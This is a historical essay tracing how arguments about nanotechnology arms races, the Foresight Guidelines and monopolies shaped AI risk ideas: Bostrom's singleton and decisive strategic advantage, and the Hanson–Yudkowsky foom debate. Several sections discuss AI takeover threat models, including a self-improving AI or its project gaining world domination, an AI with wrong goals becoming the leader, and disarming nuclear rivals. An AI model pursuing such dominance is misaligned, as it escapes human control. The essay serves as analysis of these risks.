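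More also objected on moral grounds that Joy counted the risk of extinction but gave little weight to the people who would go on dying of diseases that the new technologies might cure. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is the safe bet because it requires little sacrifice and may save the believer from hell. Relinquishment looks like a safe bet only if it requires little sacrifice and would work, and More denied both.

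Freitas and Merkle argued in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that attempts to block research would fail and would mostly slow the responsible groups working on defences. Vandermolen, an American naval officer, argued in *Molecular Nanotechnology and National Security* (2006) that countries that obeyed a ban would have no defence against one that cheated. They could protect themselves only by running secret programmes, which would also break the ban. Suspicion could therefore end the ban even if nobody had cheated at first.

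This is a strong argument against a ban that only the conscientious would obey, but it rests on the assumption that the cheats could succeed alone. Foresight itself expected the full technology to take decades, even with open research. A few hidden laboratories, cut off from conferences, suppliers and most of the world's chemists, might need far longer, and that delay could be worthwhile. The argument is much stronger if the cheat is a great power with its own chemists and suppliers, as the Soviet Union was.

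More's alternative also has a drawback that he did not discuss. If safety depends on the careful developers finishing first, they have a reason to skip any precaution that slows them down, which would encourage a race to the bottom on safety. He could ignore this problem when he considered only nanotechnology, because the known precautions were mostly design choices that took little time. But he applied the same reasoning to AI, where he thought it futile to prevent development and wanted people to prepare measures against rogue machines. Joy had also covered both technologies in one essay, so his call to stop and More's reply both already applied to AI.

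### Why several programmes looked worse than one

Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, the founders of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, sought a position between Joy and More. In KurzweilAI's *Revolution in a Box*, they agreed that the technology was risky and argued that responsible people should therefore develop it quickly, since the only realistic alternative was irresponsible development. They also opposed letting a single nation, bloc or company monopolise it.

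Their main worry was the number of programmes. The Center argued that each one would be another place from which somebody could steal the technology. If each programme has an independent 10 percent chance of losing control of its work, for example, the chance that at least one of five does so is 41 percent. The Center also argued that each country with its own programme would be another possible competitor in an arms race. Vandermolen added that when several programmes succeed to different degrees, the leader is less likely to accept regulation that would take away its lead.

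Treder wrote in his IEET essay that he did not expect deterrence to keep such rivals in check. Cold War governments could follow each other's nuclear programmes because these needed large industrial plants. With molecular manufacturing, a country could build vast numbers of new weapons overnight, so no government would know how strong its neighbour might be the following week. Treder conceded that this uncertainty might make governments cautious, but he thought it could also tempt them to strike before others caught up. More states would probably have such weapons than have nuclear ones, and rival factions inside a country might have them too.

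Like Gubrud, he thought local production would weaken trade as a safeguard against war, and he expected the transition itself to be disruptive. He valued the world steel industry at more than $700 billion and noted that China's growth relied on over $40 billion a year of foreign investment, which could stop if foreigners no longer bought Chinese goods. He described an economic collapse that would hit exporters first, before most countries had become self-sufficient, so the danger of war might be greatest during the transition.

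Treder's *Nano-Guns, Nano-Germs, and Nano-Steel* (2006) compared a country without molecular manufacturing to the Inca army of 80,000 that Francisco Pizarro defeated in 1532 with 169 men. If only one side had the technology, a war might end quickly and leave the victor in command of the world, but if both sides had it, the war could last much longer and kill billions. This argument gives every government a reason to start its own programme, the outcome the Center wanted to avoid.

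The Center proposed a single crash programme that would finish before any competitor. Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, described a sealed, centrally controlled nanofactory that people could use widely without being able to make dangerous products. As Vandermolen describes the plan, the programme would give these factories to countries around the world, starting with the poorest, so that few would want to develop their own. Each factory would destroy itself if anyone tried to open it. The plan was a defensive monopoly on the means of production, with the products shared out. But distributing many factories with the same lock would give attackers many chances to break it. If a million factories each had a one-in-a-million chance of being cracked, the chance that at least one would be cracked is 63 percent. The programme also had to finish first to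 prevent a race, so its managers would have been under pressure to release the factory before they had finished testing the lock.

Phoenix later changed his mind and came to fear a large lead more than a large number of developers. According to notes from a 2014 conversation (Open Philanthropy, 2014), he thought gradual development by a scattered community of "makers" would be safer than a Manhattan Project, because it would have no military component and no country would be likely to get far enough ahead to upset the others.

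The Center's main concern throughout was how people would use the technology. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix listed a fast arms race leading to global war as the first danger, followed by economic disruption and worldwide oppression. They worried less about careless engineering, partly because they believed a factory could be made safe.

### Companies as competitors

The Center also set up a task force in 2005 to study the effects of molecular manufacturing, and its members published essays the following year. In one of these essays, "Corporate Cornucopia", Michael Vassar considered what would be different if companies developed the technology commercially. Joy had expected companies to do most of the work, but Drexler, Gubrud and Treder had written mainly about governments, so the essay was a useful correction.

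Commercial rivals would have good reasons to follow some of the Foresight rules. A company that sold an unrestricted nanofactory might sell only one, because the buyer could use it to make more and give them away. The company would want to lock the design and stop its machines from copying themselves without permission. The Guidelines recommended encryption partly to discourage piracy, so this safety measure would also protect profits.

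They would diverge over what customers could make. A factory that refuses to build weapons, drugs or copies of patented goods is less useful than one that builds anything. If one company sold factories with strict limits and another sold them with looser ones, some buyers would prefer the second, and the first would have to relax its limits or lose sales. The nanotechnology debate therefore had the elements of an argument about a race to the bottom between companies with no wish to harm anyone. Yudkowsky's version concerned a different problem, builders who skimped on the safety of the AI itself, and the later formal models of safety-cutting address that problem.

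Vassar, who had studied commercial races in nanotechnology, later ran the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with AI. This does not show that the institute learned about such races from him.

### Guidelines for Friendly AI

The link between the Foresight Guidelines and AI is much better documented. In 2001 the Singularity Institute published *Creating Friendly AI*, along with a short set of guidelines for people building AI. Yudkowsky told *Wired* that year that he hoped these guidelines would become for AI what Foresight's were for nanotechnology. He was a Foresight Senior Associate, and Foresight had discussed drafts of the nanotechnology rules at its meetings.

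Yudkowsky borrowed Foresight's method, in which a small non-profit organisation would write design rules for a technology that did not yet exist and developers would adopt them voluntarily before any government acted. The rules had little in common. Foresight's were meant to stop a machine from copying itself in the wrong place and did not have to address its goals. Yudkowsky's were mostly about motives. He recommended that an AI have friendliness as its highest goal and treat its own understanding of that goal as possibly mistaken. The closest match was between his proposal that an AI stop for inspection when it began to improve suddenly and Foresight's built-in limits on replication.

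He did not adopt the plan to put those who refused the rules at a disadvantage, but he still expected safety to take little extra work. That assumption made voluntary compliance look realistic, as the sealed factory had for Foresight's guidelines. It was much less secure, though, because engineers could explain why a machine without its vitamin would stop, while nobody had shown how to give an AI a goal that it would keep.

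### What became of both sets

Foresight's rules reached Congress in June 1999, when Merkle attached a draft to his testimony. Peterson and Kurzweil testified before the House Science Committee in April 2003. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the House then drew on the Guidelines to word an amendment to its nanotechnology bill, which called for a study of whether standards were needed for self-replicating machines, encryption, defensive technologies and the use of nanotechnology to develop AI. Freitas and Merkle complained that the final law required only a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible. They overstated the loss, because the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) includes the proceedings of a March 2005 workshop on standards and guidelines for responsible development.

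Industry was less interested. Zyvex was the first company to support the Guidelines, but it employed Merkle and Freitas, who had helped to write them. Jacobstein admitted that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation had "made acceptance difficult". He rewrote the rules as scorecards, reaching a sixth draft by April 2006. Researchers, companies and governments would rate their own compliance from 0 to 5, but this would put no pressure on competitors who did not fill in the scorecards.

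Foresight had meanwhile joined the American group advising the International Organization for Standardization on nanotechnology. *Foresight's Standards for Molecular Nanosystems* divides that work into four parts: terminology, measurement, health and environmental safety, and specifications for materials. None was devoted to replicators. The standards bodies were dealing with the powders and coatings that companies already sold.

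The AI guidelines had less effect. No major AI company adopted them, and Yudkowsky came to regard the 2001 paper as out of date. After he changed his mind in late 2002, a short list of recommendations was of little use. Foresight's rules had failed to bind anyone because nobody was building replicators. Many people were building AI in 2001, but few expected their programs to become dangerous, so they had no reason to follow rules written for dangerous ones.

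## Bostrom, 2002 to 2014: from nanotechnology to decisive strategic advantage

Neither Foresight's rules nor Yudkowsky's could bind a government that refused them. In *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on threats to the whole human future, Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, discussed assemblers and argued that a responsible country might in the end have to use force against such a government. Over the next twelve years he worked out how a lead in AI could let one group dominate the world, using several ideas he had first applied to nanotechnology.

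The paper grew out of the nanotechnology circle. Bostrom presented an earlier version at a Foresight gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001, and in a note for Foresight's website, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he wondered whether it might become a Foresight white paper. He thanked Gubrud, Treder, Freitas and Hanson for comments and Joy for discussions, and he cited Drexler, Gubrud, McCarthy and the Foresight Guidelines. His views on nanotechnology clearly came from this circle, but it is harder to establish which of them he later applied to AI.

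### Nanotechnology first, superintelligence fourth

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He listed the ways a sudden disaster might cause extinction, roughly from most to least probable. The first four were deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation that people may be living in, and badly programmed superintelligence. A superintelligence is a mind far better than the best human minds in practically every field. Bostrom offered the order only as a starting point for discussion, but he thought it misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25 percent.

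Bostrom's reasons for putting nanotechnology first came from Drexler and Gubrud. He expected dangerous replicators to come before defences against them, and he feared that even if defences against terrorists arrived in time, an arms race between states might still lead to war.

The entry on superintelligence describes a design mistake and doesn't mention rivals. Programmers might tell the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it would turn the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom wrote that a small group controlling the first superintelligence could choose its goals and perhaps form a world government that reflected only the group's values. In that case the machine works as intended, and the danger comes from the size of the group's lead.

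### Striking first to stop an assembler

Bostrom made the case for force through a hypothetical. In it, a leading laboratory has just built a general assembler. Experts can already predict that dangerous replicators will be much easier to make than a reliable defence against them, and plans for such replicators may already be on the internet as a result of design-ahead work. Most of the research is public, so other laboratories will soon have assemblers too. Eventually, somebody will release a replicator that destroys the biosphere.

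Bostrom concluded that responsible states would have to restrict and monitor the use of assemblers everywhere until defences were in place. If a country refused, they would try persuasion first, then pressure, and finally threats or force. He argued that merely deciding to press ahead without adequate regulation would be an act of aggression, because it would put the world at greater risk than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. He wanted any attack to be no larger than necessary and thought the attackers might owe the country's people compensation.

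This is Drexler's defensive monopoly without his promise to leave foreign governments in control at home. The conclusion is hard to resist if every part of the hypothetical is true, but a real government would have to act before it knew whether it was. Bostrom ruled out waiting for a demonstration of the danger, since that might kill everyone. The policy would also be hardest to enforce against the countries closest to building an assembler. They would probably include nuclear powers, which the leader could not safely attack until it had used its assemblers to build a way of disarming them. If the leader announced the policy in advance, these countries would have good reason to hide their laboratories and keep their missiles ready.

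### Choosing what to speed up

Bostrom hoped that governments could avoid such choices through differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. He doubted that anyone could enforce a perfect ban on a profitable technology, and a single breach might be fatal if the technology was a machine that copies itself. But governments and funders could still influence which technologies came first. For nanotechnology, this meant deploying defences before many independent powers had the means to attack, and for biology, it meant speeding up vaccines, drugs and sensors while delaying the tools of biological warfare.

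The proposal combined Joy's restraint with More's haste, but it had a loophole. Bostrom considered work that helped attack and defence equally to be neutral, unless "countries we identify as responsible" did it, in which case it was an advantage because it would increase their superiority over potential enemies. Nearly every government regards itself as responsible, so nearly any of them could use this clause to justify a race.

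### Which should come first

AI was harder to classify, because a superintelligence might be both the greatest danger and the best protection against other dangers. In 2002 Bostrom put it among the technologies to speed up. He argued that people would have to face its risks eventually, and that superintelligence would shorten the interval between dangerous replicators and adequate defences. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, except by making it easier to copy human minds onto computers, if that turned out to be the better route.

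Bostrom put the argument most plainly in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both nanotechnology and superintelligence, but if superintelligence comes first, it may remove the danger from nanotechnology. He concluded that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". Yudkowsky had already used the same reasoning to support his deadline. Bostrom may have taken the argument from a draft of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, which his 2002 paper cites.

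Suppose nanotechnology has a 20 percent chance of destroying humanity, superintelligence has a 30 percent chance, and a safe superintelligence would eliminate the danger from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity's chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 percent. If superintelligence comes first, the chance is 70 percent. Superintelligence should come first whatever the two numbers are, as long as it is equally risky in either order.

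But superintelligence may be less risky if it comes later. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, set the benefits of an early arrival against the extra time that delay would give people to learn how to control such a machine. Let n be the risk from nanotechnology, s the risk from an early superintelligence and s′ the risk from a later, better prepared one. Letting nanotechnology come first is the safer choice if

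(1 − n)(1 − s′) > 1 − s, which means s′ < (s − n)/(1 − n).

With the numbers above, waiting is justified only if the extra time cuts the risk from superintelligence from 30 percent to below 12.5 percent. If an early superintelligence had a 60 percent chance of killing everyone, cutting that to below 50 percent would be enough. If nanotechnology is at least as dangerous as an early superintelligence, no amount of preparation justifies waiting, because even a perfectly safe superintelligence could not make up for the risk from nanotechnology while waiting. In 2002 Bostrom had ranked nanotechnology as more likely to cause human extinction, and his ranking almost guaranteed that he would favour haste. Someone who reversed the ranking could use the same argument to favour delay.

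The formula also assumes that nanotechnology will arrive first if people wait. Suppose that delaying AI by ten years brings only a 10 percent chance of nanotechnology arriving first. The delay then adds a 2 percent risk from nanotechnology, and it is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from superintelligence from 30 percent to below about 28.6 percent. With no assembler in sight, the original argument gives little reason to hurry, and anyone who wants to hurry for safety's sake has to name another danger that AI would remove, such as engineered disease.

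*Superintelligence* distinguishes state risks from step risks. State risks, such as an asteroid strike, build up for as long as people remain exposed to them. Step risks, such as the risk of crossing a minefield, come from making a transition, and moving faster doesn't necessarily reduce them. If the other dangers amount to 0.1 percent a year, delaying the transition by a decade lowers the chance of survival by about one percentage point, and a small gain in the safety of the transition would outweigh that loss.

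Extra time also helps only if people use it. *The Central Argument Map*, a university seminar's diagram of the book's reasoning, includes the objection that society will prepare seriously only once research on superintelligence is under way, so an early start would give it longer to get ready. This would favour starting early and going slowly. But competitors may not go slowly, as Bostrom and two colleagues argued in a formal model called "Racing to the Precipice".

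Another weakness of the argument for putting superintelligence first is its assumption that a superintelligence would be used to defend everyone against nanotechnology. If two hostile states each had one, they might use them to design nanotechnological weapons, which would increase the danger. The argument works only if the world has either one trustworthy superintelligence or some authority over all of them.

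### The singleton

Bostrom called such an authority a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. In a mailing-list message of November 1998 he was still looking for a good definition, and he explained the idea by contrasting it with Hanson's model of a wasteful race to colonise space. The 2002 paper used it to address another worry about competition, that beings who spent time on play or other unproductive pleasures would lose out to beings who only worked. These early discussions did not present the singleton as a remedy for a nanotechnology arms race.

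Nanotechnology soon became one of the main arguments for it. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom advised states to stop seeking security through unilateral strength and to create "an integrated international security system". He very probably took that phrase from Gubrud's 1997 paper, which he cited, and he thanked Gubrud for comments.

*What is a Singleton?* (2005) shows the transfer to AI more directly. It lists arms races, including races in nanotechnological weapons, first among the problems a singleton would solve, citing Gubrud. Bostrom also warns that a single state or group might obtain "a decisive technological advantage", and gives superintelligence and advanced molecular nanotechnology as examples. He describes how a singleton might form if an agency gained a decisive lead in either technology and used its superiority to stop others from catching up. A footnote to this passage cites Drexler's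 *Engines of Creation*. Bostrom was already treating a lead in AI and a lead in nanotechnology as the same kind of event nine years before *Superintelligence*.

Bostrom's concept of a singleton is much broader than a world government. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that quietly enforced a few basic rules. It could even be a universal moral code that gave people reason to enforce it on one another. All these arrangements can solve problems that require global cooperation. But because the word covers both democracy and tyranny, an argument for "a singleton" means little until somebody specifies which kind. Bostrom acknowledged that if a singleton went bad, no neighbouring state could overtake it, take in its refugees or provide a better example. He still thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually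 form one.

A singleton could also decide the order in which technologies are developed. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a patient singleton with no better technology than people have now "could afford to go slow". It could postpone synthetic biology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence until it had improved education and its own decision-making. Separate states cannot easily do this, because each has to worry about what the others are developing.

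### A lead large enough to dominate the world

*Superintelligence* used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for Drexler's idea of an overwhelming lead. A project has a decisive strategic advantage if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Bostrom asked separately whether any project would gain such an advantage and whether that project would use it to form a singleton.

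The answer to the first question depends on how far ahead the leading project is and how fast the takeoff is, meaning AI's rise from human level to far beyond it. To estimate likely leads, Bostrom looked at six Cold War races between the United States and the Soviet Union. The leader was ahead by 49 months with the atomic bomb, 36 with the hydrogen bomb, 4 with satellites, 1 with human spaceflight, 4 with intercontinental missiles and 60 with missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, one project will probably finish before the next begins, but if it lasts decades, several projects will go through it together.

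Bostrom gave an example of a takeoff of intermediate length. Suppose AI takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover, the point after which its own work contributes most of its improvement, and three more months to become strongly superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead would finish in month 12, three months before its rival reached the crossover. Any lead longer than three months would let the leader finish before its rival reached the crossover, and five of the six Cold War leads were longer than that. If the final stage took three years, only the leads in the atomic bomb and multiple warheads would be long enough.

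A lead in AI might also grow in a way that Gubrud's replicators did not allow. His two states doubled their stocks at a constant rate, so the ratio between them stayed the same. In one of Bostrom's models, outside effort alone would double an AI's capacity every 18 months, but after the crossover the AI also works on itself. If I is its capacity and c the outside contribution, capacity grows according to

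dI/dt = (c + I)I,

starting from I = c at the crossover. The first doubling takes 7.5 months, and by just before month 18 capacity has grown a thousandfold. The equation then predicts infinite growth, although physical limits would stop it earlier.

If a rival follows the same curve six months behind, the leader has a little over twice the rival's capacity a year after the leader's crossover. When the leader reaches its thousandfold gain, the rival has grown only about fourfold, so the ratio is about 260 to 1. Without the AI's contribution, a six-month lead would give a constant advantage of only 1.26 to 1. Nearly all the leader's advantage therefore comes from the assumption that each improvement makes the next one easier. Bostrom thought this assumption plausible near human level but did not rule out a slow takeoff.

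### Drexler's leader and Bostrom's

The two leaders resemble each other closely in some respects and differ in others:

| | Drexler's leading force, 1986 | Bostrom's leading project, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | An organisation under one or more governments | A state, a company, a small group or the AI itself |
| Source of the lead | The first assembler, with weapon designs already prepared | An AI that improves itself |
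| Why a small head start matters | Factories copy themselves, so mass production takes days | Improvement speeds up after the crossover |
| How long the advantage lasts | Until others build assemblers, unless the leader stops them | Possibly for ever, if the leader disables its rivals |
| Treatment of other states | Prevent them from catching up, but leave them control at home | Possibly absorb them into a singleton |
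| Main worry about the leader | Its government may abuse its power | The AI may have the wrong goals, or its owners may abuse it |

The largest change is that the AI itself might become the leader. Drexler worried mainly about the owners of assemblers, because the assemblers would do what their owners programmed them to do. In Bostrom's account, a project might win the race and then lose control of its AI, in which case rivals would have been right to fear the project, whatever its intentions.

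Drexler's influence is harder to see in the 2014 book than in the 2005 note. The main text of the chapter on decisive strategic advantage mentions neither Drexler nor nanotechnology, and its examples are nuclear weapons, rockets and secret codes. The acknowledgements thank Drexler for discussions and research help. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a later blog post, traces the concept's origins in AI theory to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and to Vinge, who popularised Good's argument. That argument explains how an AI might pull ahead. By 1986 Drexler had added an account of what a government might do with such a lead, and the American nuclear monopoly gave Bostrom a historical case. Bostrom drew on all of these, so his concept comes only partly from nanotechnology.

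### Can a leader stay ahead?

A leader that competitors can copy will not stay far ahead. Bostrom pointed out that spies and published research helped the country that was behind in many of the Cold War races, and that knowing something is possible encourages others to build it. But he argued that copying becomes harder when the gap is large, because a follower may lack the earlier tools it needs to use the leader's latest discoveries, much as a cyclist who falls too far behind loses the shelter of the riders in front. An American military study, *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, found that stealth technology gave a long advantage and early-warning radar a short one. Six examples from one rivalry, the Cold War, are therefore a weak basis for predicting how long a lead in AI would last.

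Some critics thought a small project would run into trouble long before it dominated anyone. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a discussion of Bostrom's book led by Katja Grace, participants considered an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant thought this bar too high, since it might be enough to outmatch a well-chosen part of the world, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that a thousandfold gain would still leave the team smaller than the world's armed forces. He thought a state was more likely to seize such a firm's assets than the firm was to seize everyone else's. His objection is strong unless the jump in ability is sudden and surprises governments, which he accepted was possible.

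In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo granted that one project might not leap far ahead of everyone by itself, but argued from historical cases that a leader might still gain a decisive advantage during a gradual takeoff. A gradual takeoff makes it more likely that the leader is a state, or a company under a state's protection, because governments have time to notice. Bostrom expected governments to nationalise promising projects, which would make his leading project something like Drexler's leading force.

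Secrecy could in principle protect a small project, and Bostrom thought an AI would keep secrets better than people do, because its parts would have no grievances and rivals could not bribe them. In 2014 he saw little sign that intelligence agencies were looking for promising AI projects, but he expected this to change once respected scientists believed that superintelligence might be near. It has changed. *AI and International Security* (2026), by Jason Pruet, Anna Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI, draws on interviews with senior national security leaders and examines AI's effects on military deterrence and the balance of power. Governments that are watching a project can copy, steal or sabotage it. Bostrom warned that a powerful state might destroy a foreign project it could not acquire, so a leader that failed to keep its lead secret might be attacked before it could use that lead.

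### Nuclear weapons and factories

Bostrom thought the United States might have had, or been able to gain, a decisive military advantage during the four years when it alone had nuclear weapons. The mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening or launching an attack on the Soviet Union. The United States instead proposed in 1946 to put nuclear technology under an international agency, but Stalin refused. A participant in Grace's discussion doubted that the advantage was decisive, because the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942.

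Bostrom gave several reasons why people with such an advantage might hold back. They dislike gambling everything for more power, they follow moral rules, they cannot foresee the results, and members of a conspiracy have to fear one another. A single AI might have none of these inhibitions. A large enough technological lead would also make conquest easier. He imagined a country that could disarm all the others at the press of a button without hurting anyone, and thought such a first strike would be much more tempting.

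That button is very hard to build when rivals have nuclear weapons. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, from the same blog as the history of the term, explains that a state would have to find submarines and mobile launchers, hit them precisely, and intercept the missiles that survived. If a rival has 400 warheads, a strike that destroys 95 percent of them leaves 20, and defences that stop 90 percent of those still let two through. To bring the expected number well below one, the attacker might need 99 percent success at both stages, which would leave 0.04. Gubrud had described much the same combination of sensors, interceptors and quiet sabotage in 1997, with assemblers providing the equipment.

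The order-of-arrival argument treated nanotechnology as a rival technology to AI, but Bostrom also described it as a source of factories and weapons for an AI. In 2003 he wrote that a superintelligence would probably develop mature molecular manufacturing, and listed among its uses weapons "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power", citing *Engines of Creation*. *Superintelligence* includes nanofactories and assemblers among the means by which an AI might strike or transform the Earth's surface.

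A leader without assemblers would still be limited by ordinary industrial production. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a century of progress compressed into a decade, and notes that the last century produced jet aircraft, stealth, reconnaissance satellites and the atomic bomb. At that rate, a one-year lead would be worth about ten years of ordinary progress. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. But Gubrud had pointed out that Iraq was never the equal of its opponents. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons.

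Design and production might also speed up by different amounts. Suppose a leader is one year ahead in AI and can design a working missile shield almost at once, but needs three years to launch the satellites. Its rival will have the same design after one year, two years before the leader's shield is complete. The rival can then start building its own shield, add warheads or attack the unfinished satellites. Drexler's leading force would not have had this problem, because its factories could copy themselves in hours. An AI project would need robots and automated factories that could grow nearly as fast, or a way to win without building much, such as breaking into its rivals' computers.

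## Yudkowsky and Hanson, 2008: could one project outrun the world?

In Bostrom's scenario, the leading project has to pull ahead of a world that sells it chips, electricity and machinery and does most of the research it relies on. Robin Hanson thought this dependence made a runaway lead very unlikely. Yudkowsky thought a molecular factory might manage without the rest of the world, and that this would be easier still for an AI. They argued about it for weeks in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself so fast that nobody could keep up.

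Yudkowsky used nanotechnology as a test case. He suggested settling the disagreement there if they could, because "nanotech is much easier to understand".

### An objection from 1999

Hanson had made his main objection nine years earlier. In *Dreams of Autarky*, sent to the Extropian mailing list, Hanson (1999) argued that many visions of the future assume an unusual degree of autarky, or self-sufficiency. His examples included "genie" factories that make almost anything from a few standard molecules, software with a person's general knowledge, and a "local singularity", in which one small group keeps improving its own abilities until it can take over everything. Some people expected a local singularity to happen through nanotechnology and others through AI, and Hanson doubted both because they assumed this self-sufficiency.

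In the fuller essay, Hanson argued that people would not give up the worldwide division of labour that had made them rich. The world economy was doubling roughly every fifteen years because each part of it used advances made in the others. When regions had been isolated, the smaller ones grew more slowly. He also thought assemblers alone would change less than people expected. Manufacturing accounted for about 15 percent of economic output and its physical equipment for only about 5 percent, and nanotechnology would directly make only the equipment cheaper. A factory that ran itself would also have to find and repair its own faults and deal with waste, which would take much better AI than anyone had.

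Hanson found it hard to take seriously the fear that a small laboratory might conquer the world. Yudkowsky partly agreed, saying a takeover would need at least a small country or a major corporation, and more likely a large country, unless AI could already do much of the design work. But he thought even crude nanotechnology could be enough to conquer most countries if it could slip past security and cause small explosions at precisely chosen points. Hanson replied that this vastly underestimated the difficulty, and cited Pinky and the Brain, the cartoon mice who fail to take over the world in every episode.

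In *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, Hanson granted that a factory able to copy itself in much less than a year could give its first owner a large, sudden and destabilising cost advantage. The size of the advantage would depend on how expensive production had been just before. Its suddenness would depend on the replication time, the length of the lead and whether designs that used the new factories were ready. Drexler and Gubrud had relied on the same conditions, so Hanson's disagreement with them was about how likely those conditions were.

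### The company that kept its tools to itself

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. It would develop a set of tools that helped improve one another, keep the main improvements secret, and emerge only when its costs were so low that it could dominate most industries. He asked what evidence would persuade an investor that this could work.

Hanson's real-world example was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools for building better tools. Engelbart's team produced a working hypertext system, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and shared text. He had seen what was coming years before almost anyone else, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Its tools had never made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson argued that a useful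 tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have taken over the world, but he thought the reason was specific to computing.

### A factory without suppliers

Yudkowsky began "Total Nano Domination", posted on 27 November 2008, by asking why no group had ever turned a lead in computing into lasting dominance, even though engineers use computers to design better computers. He answered that each group controls only a small part of the process. Engelbart could improve his software, but he had to buy chips from a company like Intel and power from the electricity company, and he could not make either better or cheaper. If chips and electricity make up half of a company's costs, even infinitely productive programmers can only halve its total costs.

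A molecular factory could escape this limit. It would build from atoms, which it could get anywhere, and if it could make solar cells, it could supply its own energy too. Each improvement would then make the next one easier for the same group.

Yudkowsky described the threshold using k, which in reactor physics is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. For technology, k is the number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. If k is 0.9, a chain that starts with one improvement dies out after about ten. If k is 1.1, the chain keeps growing, and its fiftieth round brings more than a hundred improvements.

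A single group can take over only if its own k exceeds 1. Suppose each advance in computing leads to 1.1 others worldwide, but only one in a hundred of those happens in the company that made the advance. Computing as a whole then grows faster and faster, but the company's own k is only 0.011, so it never pulls ahead. This is Hanson's picture of innovation in Yudkowsky's terms.

Yudkowsky thought the first group with assemblers would not automatically win. He imagined a hundred competing groups, one of which succeeds a week before the others. A week might be enough time for replicators to spread, since Freitas had calculated that some could spread across the Earth in two days, but the winner would also have to design weapons or some other means of governing. Self-replication would probably arrive in stages. A machine might make 50 percent of its own parts, then 90, then 99, while its owners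 still had to buy one expensive chip. By the time one country's machines could copy themselves using only raw materials from the environment, other countries would have machines that copied themselves from prepared ingredients, and would still have their nuclear missiles.

Yudkowsky therefore accepted that nanotechnology might arrive smoothly, with no state ever far ahead, mainly because he expected debugging to be hard. He thought Drexler's *Nanosystems* was suitably cautious everywhere except in assuming that a broken part fails at once, visibly and without side effects. Programmers control every bit in a computer, yet it still takes millions of programmers to make the bits do what people want. This was a large change from 2001, when he had seen no path through nanotechnology that avoided a short war.

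### One day, or fifty minutes

Yudkowsky's concession applied only while people did the designing. He next supposed that the world already had mature nanotechnology and that several states were racing to produce uploads, the copied human minds that Hanson called ems. In his scenario, one state's uploads become healthy enough to do research a day before anyone else's. They run on computers built from molecular parts, which are powerful enough to let them think 10,000 times faster than people.

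In the first hour the uploads do more than a year's thinking, and Yudkowsky imagined they might use it to reach 100,000 times human speed. In the second hour they do eleven years' thinking and reach a million times human speed. If they only kept that speed for the remaining 22 hours, they would do about 2,500 years of thinking before the next state's uploads started work.

The result depends almost entirely on the hardware available when the first uploads arrive. If they ran at a hundredth of human speed because computers were still slow, a one-day lead would be worth about 14 minutes of thought. Yudkowsky made this point and concluded that such a world would avoid the danger unless a small group found a very fast way of raising its intelligence. In effect, a lead is worth its length multiplied by the speed at which the leader can think. When Hanson asked whether the scenario relied on factories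 doubling in much less than a day, Yudkowsky replied that production was not the main point, because a cubic metre of molecular computers and a megawatt of power would be enough to run more uploads than a large human research team.

In his other example, every state already has uploads running at 10,000 times human speed, and one state discovers how to make its uploads think 50 percent faster, fifty minutes before its rivals do. Fifty minutes is nearly a year to the uploads, so the faster ones gain almost half a year of extra thought. If they use it to find two more improvements of the same size, they will think 3.4 times as fast as their rivals, and still 2.25 times as fast once the rivals discover the original improvement.

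In Yudkowsky's scenario, a laboratory result could matter within minutes only because nanofactories could rebuild every computer at once. Today a 50 percent improvement in a laboratory becomes, in his words, "merely one more article on Slashdot", a technology news site, because somebody has to build a new chip factory before anyone benefits. He imagined a defence minister learning of a better battery and having five minutes to work out how it changed the balance of power. Yudkowsky thus extended Gubrud's worry about how fast a state could build weapons to include how fast it could improve them.

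Both examples assume that more thinking keeps producing large gains. If each 50 percent improvement takes twice as much thought as the last, the leader's extra half-year soon runs out. Yudkowsky also conceded that the states might share everything and stay level, or that each might get most of its ideas from outside, so faster research at home would make little difference. If 5 percent of a group's progress comes from its own work, making that work 50 percent faster speeds up its progress by only 2.5 percent.

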